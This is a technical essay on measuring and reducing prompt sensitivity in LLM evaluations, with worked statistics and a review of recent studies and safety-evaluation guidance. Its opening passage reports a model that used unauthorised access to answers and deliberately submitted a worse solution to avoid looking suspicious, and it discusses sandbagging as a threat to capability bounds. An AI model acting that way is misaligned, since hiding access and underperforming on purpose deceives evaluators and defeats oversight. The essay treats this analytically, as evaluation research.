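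Beliefs about consequences can also lower a score. A model is sandbagging when it scores below its ability because it has been given, or infers, a reason to do so, such as a statement that a high score will lead to restrictions or retraining. Højmark and colleagues cite a related case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model was hiding its access to the answers rather than an ability, and a single case doesn't show how often models sandbag.

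Running the same items with and without the statement about consequences can reveal sandbagging that the statement causes. It can't rule out other sandbagging, because a model that infers the consequences from other clues may hold back in both conditions. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Testing an incentive on extraction

The main prompt for an extraction test is better without threats, stated stakes or offers of a tip. Templates taken from other projects are worth searching for lines such as "always provide an answer", which may do more harm than an obvious threat.

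An evaluator who still wants to try an incentive should compare it with a neutral sentence of the same length, on documents that lack some of the requested fields. Three figures help to separate the possible causes of a change in score: the parse rate, accuracy on stated fields, and the share of absent fields that the model fills in. A lower parse rate points to distraction. If accuracy on stated fields rises and the model fills in no more absent ones, the incentive has improved extraction on those documents, and a second sample should show whether the gain holds.

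## Measuring the spread of scores across prompts

Prompt spread is how much a model's scores on the same items vary across prompts with different layouts, placements or repetitions. Some of this variation comes from the prompts and some from chance, and the design of the test determines whether an evaluator can tell them apart.

### Choosing the variants

The evaluator should list the prompt variants before seeing any scores, because dropping a variant afterwards for scoring badly makes the spread look smaller than it is. A variant belongs on the list if it asks for the same task and a competent person might have written it.

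*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also requires the variants to share the same answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Across four MMLU prompts that met these conditions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off at the length limit. Without the fifth prompt, prompt effects made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. Including it and marking the truncated replies as wrong would have raised that share to 70%. One variant with a low parse rate can therefore account for most of a measured spread.

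Crossing the factors, or running every combination of them, is worthwhile if the budget allows. For the electricity invoices, two layouts, two placements and either one or two copies of the prompt make eight variants. Four have the instructions in the system message and four in the user message, so every run contributes to the comparison of placements. Every run also contributes to the comparisons of layout and number of copies.

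Testing changes in combination also shows whether they interact. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied pairs of small changes, such as typos and stray quotation marks, to MMLU questions for Qwen3-8B. Some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45%, far more than any single change. Five factors with three options each make 243 combinations, but a random sample of twenty is enough for a rough estimate of the spread.

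All the prompt variants should run on the same items with the same settings, and at least one should run twice, because answers can vary even with an identical prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If 3% of due dates change between two runs of one prompt and 4% change between two prompts, most of the 4% is probably noise.

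The noise can be large in open-ended tasks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), models suggested new uses for plastic bottles, and differences between replies by the same model to the same prompt accounted for 10.6% to 33.7% of the variance. Short extracted fields should vary much less, but a second run can easily check this.

### A worked McNemar table

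Suppose two prompts each extract the due date from the same 1,000 invoices.

| | Prompt B right | Prompt B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A right | 760 | 50 | 810 |
| Prompt A wrong | 30 | 160 | 190 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

Prompt A scores 81.0% and prompt B 79.0%. The McNemar test uses only the 80 invoices on which they differ:

χ² = (50 − 30)² / (50 + 30) = 5.0

This corresponds to p = 0.025, and the 95% interval for A's lead is roughly 0.3 to 3.7 points. If the same totals had come from two separate sets of 1,000 invoices, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 points instead of 0.9, and p would be about 0.26. Testing both prompts on the same invoices removes the chance that one prompt gets an easier set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for the same reason. When fewer than about 25 items differ, an exact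 binomial test on those items is safer than χ².

Ten prompts make 45 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for that many tests requires χ² above about 10.6, which the example doesn't reach. It is often better to choose one main prompt in advance and compare the other nine with it, which lowers the threshold to about 7.7.

The test also assumes that the items are independent, but five fields from one invoice are not, since a badly scanned page can cause errors in all of them. To account for this, an evaluator with 200 invoices can draw 200 at random with replacement, keep all the fields and all the prompts' results for each one, and recompute the difference between prompts. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator can use the middle 95% of the differences as a 95% confidence interval.

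*A Calibrated Instrument* resamples whole questions in this way because paraphrases of one question are not independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for paired comparisons, cites work in which standard errors that accounted for such clustering were more than three times as large as the usual ones.

### More items or more prompts

A simple model shows what each kind of extra data can do. Let the result of prompt v on item i be

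Y = μ + a + b

Here μ is the average over all plausible prompts and items, a is the amount by which prompt v raises or lowers every result, and b is everything specific to item i. If the evaluator draws V prompts and N items at random, the error in the average score is the mean of V values of a plus the mean of N values of b. The variance of a mean of independent values is the variance of one value divided by their number, and the variances of independent errors add up, so

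variance of the score = prompt variance / V + item variance / N

For answers marked right or wrong, the item variance is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the prompts' scores have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the prompt variance is 0.03² = 0.0009.

| Design | Prompt term | Item term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 1,000 items | 0.00090 | 0.00016 | 3.3 |
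| Ten prompts, the same 1,000 items | 0.00009 | 0.00016 | 1.6 |
| One prompt, 10,000 items | 0.00090 | 0.000016 | 3.0 |

The last two designs both take 10,000 calls, but the one with ten prompts has about half the standard error. With a single prompt, the standard error can't fall below 3 points, no matter how many invoices are used.

Most evaluators would report a standard error of 0.4 points for the third design, because they count only the item term. That figure is correct for a firm that will use exactly this prompt, but too small for a claim about how the model performs across reasonable prompts. Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of replies. With one judge model, one prompt and 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, they contained it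 more often because they were wider.

The simple model leaves out interaction between prompts and items, where a prompt helps on some invoices and hurts on others. Messing's full model has a separate term for this, divided by both the number of prompts and the number of items. With one prompt, the 0.16 already includes the interaction, but with several, the simple model overstates the error because it doesn't divide the interaction by the number of prompts. If half of the 0.16 came from interaction, the standard error with ten prompts would be 1.3 points instead of 1.6.

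Extra prompts matter less when the spread is small. The prompt term is larger than the item term once N exceeds the item variance divided by the prompt variance, which is 178 items in this example. Messing's four MMLU prompts suggest a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which would raise that threshold to about 3,300 items at 80% accuracy. With a pool of 200 questions, Messing's procedure therefore added new questions first, and new prompts only when the questions ran out. At larger budgets, its error was roughly half that of an evaluation that used a single prompt.

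Repeating the same prompt on the same item helps least. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) divides the item term into two parts:

variance = (μ − μ² − σ²) / (nk) + σ² / n

Here n is the number of items, k is the number of runs per item, and σ² is the variance between items in how often the model gets them right. Adding runs reduces only the first part. With 1,000 items, 80% accuracy and σ² = 0.12, using five runs per item instead of one lowers the standard error from 1.26 to 1.13 points, and more runs can't bring it below 1.10.

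*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way to choose k, the number of times each item is run. The evaluator runs 100 random items ten times each, then picks a k large enough that the average variance within items, divided by k, is small compared with the variance between the items' averages.

### Which summary answers which question

Ten scores can go into a report as one number or several, and each number answers a different question.

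| Summary | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median | How does the model do with a typical prompt? | Depends on which variants are on the list |
| Worst case | How badly could a poor prompt do? | One broken variant can decide it |
| Best case | How well can the model do when asked well? | Luck inflates it |
| Range | How much can the choice of prompt matter? | Grows as the list gets longer |
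| Share of items that flip | Can a user rely on a single answer? | Includes run-to-run noise |

The range is the most common measure of prompt spread, but it is one of the hardest to compare between studies because it tends to grow with the number of prompts. If prompt scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected range is about 9 points for ten prompts and 15 for a hundred. The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, so it makes sense to report it too, along with the number of prompts.

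Quantiles are another way to make the extremes less dependent on one prompt. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) treats the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an unskilled user might get.

Worst-case figures depend heavily on which prompt variants the list includes. Romanou and colleagues tested typos, deleted words and odd spacing on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful of these word-level changes lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. The most harmful paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points, respectively. The larger figures are relevant to a service whose users type in a hurry, but have little relevance to a firm with one proofread template.

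A change can also reorder models without lowering any model's score by much. In the same study, a single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. A swap between two nearly equal models counts as an altered ranking, so some of these reorderings are probably noise.

*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) argues that developers should report stable performance, averaged over many runs, rather than peak performance. Peak performance is still useful for judging what a model can do, if the evaluator measures it properly.

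### The luck in a winning prompt

Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the evaluator scores each on a separate sample of 1,000 invoices. Each score has a standard error of 1.26 points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score overstates its prompt's accuracy by about 1.9 points. With a hundred prompts, it would overstate it by 3.2 points.

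Messing's general formula for how much reporting the best of K scores inflates the result is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws times the standard deviation of the noise. It also applies to choosing between versions of a model. Messing cites a report by Singh and colleagues that a developer tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the best result. If all 27 had been equally good, the top-scoring version would have looked about two standard errors better than it was.

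Scoring all the prompts on the same invoices reduces this bias, because an easy set of invoices helps every prompt equally and doesn't affect which one wins. Real differences between the prompts also reduce it. If their true scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of ten prompts would lead the average by about 5 points, and only about 0.8 points of that lead would be luck.

An evaluator can remove the bias by choosing the prompt on one set of invoices and reporting its score on a separate, held-out set. Splitting 1,000 invoices in half raises the standard error of the final score from 1.3 to 1.8 points, but this is usually worth it. Scoring several finalists on the held-out set and reporting the highest score would bring the bias back.

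In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two automatic methods to search for better prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions. The size of the effect in practice can be estimated by comparing two ways of reporting their results. The first takes the highest score on the evaluation questions. The second chooses the best prompt on half of these questions and scores it on the other half, averaging over ten random splits. The first gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average, for both subjects and both search methods. The bias itself could be a little smaller than this, because choosing on only half the questions may also pick slightly worse prompts.

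Their own estimates of the winner's excess are higher, at 1.0 to 3.1 points. They measure the excess against a reference score that weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally. A prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about a tenth more weight. The estimates therefore include the best prompt's real advantage as well as luck.

### Estimating the spread from fewer runs

Running 100 prompts on 1,000 invoices takes 100,000 calls. Polo and colleagues developed a cheaper method, PromptEval, which runs a small share of the prompt-item pairs and predicts the rest. It uses item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing. In the simplest version, each prompt has a quality θ and each item a difficulty β, and the chance of a right answer is

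P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The method chooses prompt-item pairs so that every prompt and every item appears about equally often, then fits θ and β to the results. For each prompt, it combines the observed answers with predicted answers for the items not tested with that prompt. Together, the predicted scores of all the prompts estimate the whole distribution.

Polo and colleagues checked PromptEval's estimates against complete results, including runs of 15 open models with 100 prompts on each of MMLU's 57 subjects. PromptEval estimated the distribution well with as many calls as two to four ordinary single-prompt evaluations, which would be 2,000 to 4,000 calls for 1,000 invoices. Estimating the median often took only 200 calls for one subject, but the 5% and 95% quantiles took more.

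The complete results also show that averaging over many subjects can hide prompt spread. Within a single subject, most models' scores had a range of about 10 points across the 100 prompts. When scores were averaged over all subjects, the ranges were much smaller, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every prompt. No prompt was consistently good for all the models, so an evaluator can't assume that a prompt that works well for one model will suit another.

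The simplest version of PromptEval assumes that a better prompt makes every item easier, so it can't predict which answers will change between prompts. PromptEval also needs a fixed list of prompts, and Zhang and colleagues point out that it doesn't correct for a search that writes new prompts in response to earlier scores. If it runs every prompt on every item, its estimate for the best prompt is the highest observed score, so the bias from picking the maximum remains.

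Later work considers how to divide an evaluation budget. Messing recommends a small pilot that pairs every prompt with every item, so that the evaluator can estimate each source of variance and calculate where further calls would help most. Lior and colleagues (2025) derive the number of repeated runs that a reliable evaluation needs, and *Don't Measure Once* (2026) describes their method.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

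All of these methods estimate averages, and an average can stay constant while individual answers change. For example, suppose two models are tested on 100 invoices with ten prompts. The first gets the same 80 invoices right under every prompt. The second gets each invoice right under eight of the ten prompts, with its failures spread so that every prompt scores exactly 80%. Both models have a mean of 80% and a range of zero. But averaged over all pairs of prompts, about 36% of invoices change between right and wrong for the second model, compared with none for the first.

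Romanou and colleagues measure this difference by splitting the variance of the marks into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within items

The variance within an item is zero if the model is right or wrong under every prompt, and highest if it is right under half of them. In the example, the total variance is 0.16 for both models, but it is all between items for the first model and all within items for the second.

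In their results, the share within items was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each version once, so these shares include some run-to-run noise.

Repeated runs can separate the effect of a prompt from random variation between runs. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question from GPQA Diamond 100 times under each prompt, at temperature 0. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". Switching between these two prompts raised or lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, but the differences cancelled out over the whole set.

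With 100 independent runs per prompt, the difference between two prompts' scores on one question has a standard deviation of at most 7 points from noise, so a 60-point gap is a real effect of the wording on that question. These researchers saw the same pattern when they later tested threats and tips.

How many of the 100 runs must be right for a question to count as correct? Meincke and colleagues tried three thresholds: all of them, 90% and a bare majority. The models did best under the majority rule. When every run had to be right, most conditions barely beat random guessing. (That comparison is harsh if the guessing rate is the usual 25% for four options, since a guesser would almost never be right 100 times in a row.)

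The thresholds would also distinguish the two imaginary models. If the second model also got each invoice right in about 80% of repeated runs, it would score 100% by majority and close to zero at the 90% threshold. The first would score 80% on both. A firm that runs each invoice once needs the plain average. If an error would be costly, it also needs to know how many invoices the model gets right every time.

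### Methods that reduce the spread

Some methods are meant to reduce a model's sensitivity rather than measure it. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk et al., 2025) compared four of these methods with an ordinary prompt containing two worked examples. The comparison covered eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters and 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten formats per task.

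- Batch calibration measures how strongly the model favours each label on average over many items, then subtracts this preference. It significantly reduced the range across formats for six of the eight models and raised average accuracy for all eight.
- Template ensembling averages the label probabilities over several formats. It reduced the range for four models but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could spoil the average.
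- Sensitivity-aware decoding penalises labels whose probability changes when random words in the input change. It ranked last of the methods on the quality of its answers.
- Fine-tuning on examples in many formats raised accuracy the most, but reduced the range for only one model.

Batch calibration assumes that the labels are about equally common. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label account for 90% of the items, batch calibration's performance fell more than any other method's. Many invoice fields are similarly unbalanced. If nine invoices in ten have no late-payment charge, the method would treat the high frequency of the correct answer "no charge" as a bias. It also can't be used on free-text fields such as supplier names.

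These methods need access to the model's probabilities or its weights, which providers of closed models often withhold. For closed models, Seleznyov and colleagues prompted the model in several formats and took the most common answer. The table shows the average range of scores across formats on ten of the tasks, in percentage points.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.0 | not tested |
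| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The larger models were much more stable, though their range still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Voting barely changed their accuracy. It also requires a separate run for each format, and the resulting score measures the model with voting, so it shouldn't be compared with another model's score from a single prompt.

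The small models' scores varied more across formats when the models wrote their answers than when a program compared the probabilities of the options. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. Hua and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because they used a judge model to mark written answers, whereas Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match after light normalisation.

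Writing a better prompt may also reduce the spread. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that higher average performance went with lower variance. They attribute this to specialist terms and explicit instructions. Part of the pattern could be a ceiling effect, since scores close to 100% have little room to vary.

### Facts, opinions and conduct

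Spread also depends on what the prompt asks about. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of questions that have correct answers, including MMLU, with three sets that ask for opinions or values, such as the World Values Survey. They tested four families of open models at temperature 0. They measured consistency for each question as the share of prompt variants that gave the most common answer, so 1 means the answer never changed.

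| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent wording | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

The figures for option order are suspiciously low. Kamal and colleagues converted relabelled answers back to the original options, but it is less clear that they did so for shuffled ones. If they compared letters instead, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent because its letter changed. Without the option-order row, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, so the gap is smaller but still there.

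Part of this variation may come from the answer scale, since moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as a full change. The result is still a reason to test more prompt variants when a label requires judgement, such as whether a customer's letter is angry, than when the answer is a date printed on the page.

Alignment evaluations, which test conduct such as honesty, have no answer key in the text either. A five-day experiment in 2026 tested 14 models, some of them at the frontier, for honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4o-mini rewrote seven base prompts in 26 ways, from adding typos to changing the tone. Each model answered each base prompt 20 times and each rewritten version four times, and other models judged the replies.

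Repeating the base prompts showed how much scores varied when the wording stayed the same. On sycophancy, almost every model's score varied more across rewordings than across repeats. The evidence of this effect was weaker for honesty and persuasion. There was no general pattern in which rewordings mattered or which models they affected, and more capable models' scores weren't reliably more stable.

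Presenting a situation as hypothetical made models more sycophantic, and this was the only consistent result. The effect was smaller in more capable models, but mainly because some older Llama models reacted strongly. Hypothetical framing arguably changes the substance of the question as well as its wording, because flattering someone about an imaginary plan has no consequences.

The small sample could account for much of the inconsistency. When a model behaves dishonestly half the time, its measured rate over four replies has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so a real shift of 10 points on one prompt would be indistinguishable from noise. Two or three base prompts per evaluation are also too few to estimate how much rewording would change scores on the full evaluations. Using the same number of calls to test more base prompts, with fewer rewordings of each, would have given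 a better estimate.

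## Choosing a prompt that tests capability fairly

When an evaluator has scores from several prompts, which one to report depends on what the score is for. Three common purposes need different prompts.

- To find out what a typical user gets, the evaluator should collect prompts of the kind that users write and average over them. If forty clerks each type their own request, the score from a carefully edited template is a poor guide to their results.
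- To find out which of two models is better under equal conditions, the evaluator has to treat both alike. That can mean the same prompt or the same amount of tuning.
- To find out what a model can do at its best, the evaluator should search for a prompt that suits it, then report the score on documents that played no part in the search.

One model might score 70% on average with the clerks' requests, 82% with a shared template and 88% with a tuned prompt. All three figures would be correct, but a clerk who expects 88% will be disappointed, and a safety evaluator who treats 70% as the model's limit will underestimate what it can do.

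### One prompt for every model, or one each

The main argument for a single fixed prompt is that it makes scores comparable, because no model can score higher by getting better instructions. It also saves work, since an evaluator with twenty models has only one prompt to write and check. If the evaluator chooses the prompt before seeing any scores, nobody can tune it to the test.

Giving every model the same prompt doesn't always give them the same chance. The prompt's writer probably tried it on one model first and revised it until that model did well. Even an untested prompt has to put the instructions somewhere, and the better placement differed between models in Eliav's essay experiment. A fixed prompt can favor one model by accident, and the evaluator can't tell which model it favors from a single set of scores.

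The case for tuning a prompt for each model is that buyers do the same. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken et al., 2026) formalizes the difference between using a shared prompt and tuning one for each model. Let S(m, p) be the score of model m with prompt p. A conventional benchmark identifies the model with the highest S(m, p₀), where p₀ is the shared prompt. A firm that will tune its prompt wants the model with the highest S(m, pₘ), where pₘ is the best prompt it can find for model m.

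Unreported differences in tuning effort can bias a comparison, as when a developer tries forty prompts on its own model and three on a competitor's. A gain from tuning may also not carry over to another model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) measured how well deployed models sorted requests by what the user wanted. One configuration change raised accuracy by 4.6 points on one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 on another and had no effect on a third. The paper concludes that a tuned prompt is specific to the model it was tuned on, and that evaluators should record which model that was.

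The evaluator can partly satisfy both sides by standardizing the procedure for choosing prompts rather than their wording. Each model then gets the same tuning documents, number of variants and stopping rule. Scoring should be identical in any case. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies in nine countries and the EU, likewise calls for the same scoring criteria and graders throughout, but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to learn what each model can do.

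### Rankings before and after tuning

Sadjoli and colleagues tested how much the choice of prompt matters. They ran five models from 2024, three closed and two open, on eight datasets, first with a standard prompt and then with instructions that an automatic optimiser had rewritten for each model. Three datasets were public benchmarks, and five came from the software company SAP. In one of the SAP datasets, models extract key-value pairs from delivery notes, which is very close to the invoice task.

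The optimiser, TextGrad, used GPT-4o to criticise the current instructions and propose new ones. It used at most 15 training examples in each of eight rounds, and kept new instructions only if they scored higher on a validation set of up to 100 examples.

To compare the rankings before and after, they used Kendall's tau. For every pair of models, it checks whether tuning kept the two in the same order. If there are no ties, then

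τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other. Five models make 10 pairs, so if 7 pairs keep their order and 3 reverse, τ is 0.4.

| Dataset | τ between rankings |
|---|---|
| Routing requests to a digital assistant | 0.95 |
| Answering questions on product documentation | 0.53 |
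| Extracting data from delivery notes | 0.40 |
| MMLU | 0.40 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.11 |
| Turning requests into database queries | 0.00 |
| Science questions (OpenBookQA) | −0.11 |
| Answering as a product consultant | −0.40 |

The average rank correlation is 0.23. Two unrelated rankings of five models would have an expected correlation of zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 on a single dataset and 0.14 for the mean of eight datasets. The observed average is therefore only about 1.6 standard deviations above zero, and far below 1, the value for identical rankings.

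This probably overstates how much tuning changed the models' ranking. Sadjoli and colleagues didn't repeat the optimisation, and they report no second run of the standard prompt, so it's unclear how often models with nearly equal scores would have changed places anyway. Tau counts a swap between two such models as heavily as a large reversal. On OpenBookQA, the models already scored very well and gained little from tuning, so small differences could easily have reordered them.

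In one surprising result, the smallest of the five models, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored highest on school mathematics after tuning. Better arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason. The optimiser may have worked poorly for the larger models, or the new instructions may have changed how models wrote their answers.

The delivery notes show more clearly how a standard prompt can mislead. One of the closed models, given that prompt, returned null where it should have returned a value. The rewritten instructions corrected this in the example that Sadjoli and colleagues print. An evaluator who saw only the first reply might have concluded that the model couldn't read the document.

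Tuning raised the highest score on every dataset, though it lowered some individual models' scores. The study tried only two optimisation methods, both with GPT-4o as the critic, and included no reasoning models. It also didn't test whether one model's tuned prompt would help the others, so it's unclear whether the improved prompts belong in a shared template or should be tuned separately for each model. The results are better evidence for tuning before a purchase than for any particular estimate of how often rankings change.

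### A rule that helped GPT-4o and hurt GPT-5

A prompt that once worked well can go out of date. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared two prompts for step-by-step reasoning on school mathematics problems. One asked the model to think step by step. The other, which Khan calls "sculpting", told the model that it was a pure mathematical reasoning engine that must use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and must not use common sense or outside knowledge.

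On 100 problems, GPT-4o got 93 right with the simple prompt and 97 with the rules. In one problem it solved only with the rules, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of guests won't come. GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice with the simple prompt, but took the 0.75 literally with the rules. On 1,317 problems, GPT-5 scored lower with the rules (94.00%) than with the simple prompt (96.36%). Khan argues that the rules stopped the weaker model from making unwarranted assumptions but made the stronger one too literal.

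In this reversal, GPT-5's loss with the rules is better supported than GPT-4o's gain. GPT-4o got four problems right only with the rules and none right only with the simple prompt. If the prompts were equally good, four differences would all favour the same prompt one time in eight, so the gain could easily be chance. GPT-5's percentages correspond to 48 errors with the simple prompt and 79 with the rules. If it missed no problem with both prompts, the McNemar statistic is 31² / 127, or 7.6, and any overlap would make it larger, so the loss is significant at the 5% level.

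Khan ran each problem only once per prompt. Khan also lists a version of GPT-5 dated October 2024, ten months before GPT-5 came out, so it isn't certain which model was tested. The scoring program searched first for the phrase "Final Answer:", which only the prompt with the rules required, so some of the 31 problems could reflect a difference in how the program parsed the replies.

Extraction prompts often contain a rule such as "use only what is written in the document". This can stop a model from supplying an address from memory, but if applied too literally, it might also keep the model from calculating a due date when the invoice gives only "payable within 21 days of issue". A rule added to prevent an older model's errors is therefore worth retesting whenever the model changes, by running the prompt with and without it.

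### What successes and failures show

For claims about what a model can do, scores work as bounds. Call a prompt legitimate if it explains the task without giving away the answers, and let C be the highest accuracy that the model could reach with any such prompt. Then, apart from sampling error,

accuracy with prompt p ≤ C

for every legitimate prompt p. A high score therefore shows that C is at least that high. A low score shows only that this prompt didn't get more out of the model, because another prompt might do better.

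Trying more prompts strengthens a negative result, but slowly. Suppose a share f of all reasonable prompts would get the model to do the task, and the evaluator draws k of them at random. The probability that all k fail is

(1 − f)ᵏ

If ten independent prompts fail, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 26% of reasonable prompts would work, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 failures. Ten variants of the same wording provide weaker evidence than ten independent prompts, but a search that tries to correct the errors it finds should provide stronger evidence. The errors can also help show whether the prompt is at fault. If a model keeps swapping two digits of the invoice number after the evaluator has changed the layout, the definitions and the output limit, the prompt is unlikely to be the cause.

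A search over prompts alone can't settle what a model could do with tools or further training, which can also raise C. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* explains that even fine-tuning may not reveal a model's full ability, because human demonstrations might teach it a worse method than the one it would otherwise use, or it might need more examples than the evaluator has. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that developers publish capability scores as lower bounds, together with the elicitation conditions, because an outsider with better software or more computing power may get more from the same model. Sandbagging, where a model holds back on purpose, would make the bound even looser.

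A high score also fails as a lower bound in three cases.

The prompt may leak the answer. If a tuned prompt includes a worked example from the same supplier as the test invoice, the model can copy the supplier's name from the example. The answer can also leak when an evaluator samples ten replies and uses the answer key to pick the best, because the score then relies on information that no user would have.

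A model may get a field right by guessing. If a field has four possible payment methods, a model that picks one at random is right 25% of the time, but at least one of ten independent guesses is right 94% of the time. Guessing is even easier when a field has one very common answer, such as a late-payment charge that few invoices have. Grynets and colleagues run a null agent, which does none of the work, to check that their metric doesn't reward the wrong behaviour. For extraction, a program that gives every field its most common value would serve the same purpose.

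The model may also have seen the documents in training. One simple check is to ask the questions without the document, because a model that still gives the right total must have memorised or guessed it. Another is to change the values in a copy of each document. If the total on an invoice changes from £84.60 to £97.15 and the model still answers £84.60, it isn't taking the total from the page.

### Agents that stop too early

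A case study from June 2026 found that simple changes to the instructions and surrounding software roughly doubled agents' scores. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a prompt that would make a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, produce poems that a hidden judge would rate highly. Opus could submit poems to the judge, up to a fixed limit, and learn from the marks.

One useful addition to the prompt was a statement that the judge's taste could be learned, that near-perfect scores were possible and that a score of about 4 out of 10 was far from the best. This made the agent learn more from each mark, and it raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.133 to 0.412 on the study's normalised scale, with a budget of 1,000 marks.

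Changing the software also helped. In the "handoff" version, each time an agent submitted its work, a fresh agent took over with the saved prompt, a summary and all the earlier results. Simply telling the agent to keep working was less effective. In 13 of 15 such runs with a budget of 10,000 marks, the agent wrote that it had reached a plateau or run out of ideas, with more than half of the budget left on average. A long message urging the agent to really try didn't help, which fits the weak results of threats and tips.

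Little of this applies to a one-page invoice, because a model that reads five fields in one reply doesn't have to decide what to try next or when to stop, as the agent in the study did. The helpful sentence also gave the agent information about how good a score was possible. The closest extraction task is one in which an agent searches hundreds of pages of accounts for hundreds of fields and decides when it has finished. If it leaves the last hundred fields blank, the evaluator should try a fresh agent on those fields before concluding that the model can't find them.

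### How much effort safety evaluators ask for

In safety testing, a negative result can help justify releasing a model, so evaluators need some idea of how hard to try to elicit a capability before accepting one. The published guidance covers how to search for effective prompts in more detail than when to stop searching.

The Network's guidance, which appeared in July 2026, divides the items into three sets with no overlap:

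- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final score only

The guidance describes tuning on the items used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It also recommends that evaluators record each change, the reason for it and its effect. The percentages for splitting items into sets are a rule of thumb, since the number of items in each set is what matters. The guidance doesn't say how many prompts are enough, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results.

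The 2025 protocol from Britain's AI Security Institute is more demanding about prompts. Researchers start with a baseline and a pilot study, then fix glaring failures and try every prompt technique that could improve performance. They also report failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute uses elicitation to model attackers with different skills and resources, which suggests that a negative result is evidence of an attacker's limits only if the evaluators tried at least as hard as that attacker could.

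Developers don't always show that their elicitation methods match the efforts of likely attackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 50% on this criterion. The framework listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools as elicitation methods, but didn't show that they met it.

In January 2026, the US standards body NIST published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until the end of March. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The Network took three principles from it: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. These principles help an evaluator weigh more tuning against its cost, but they don't set a minimum amount of tuning. The NIST centre responsible for the draft has since become the Center for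 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). In November 2026, it asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift studies measure how much a system helps people carry out a task.

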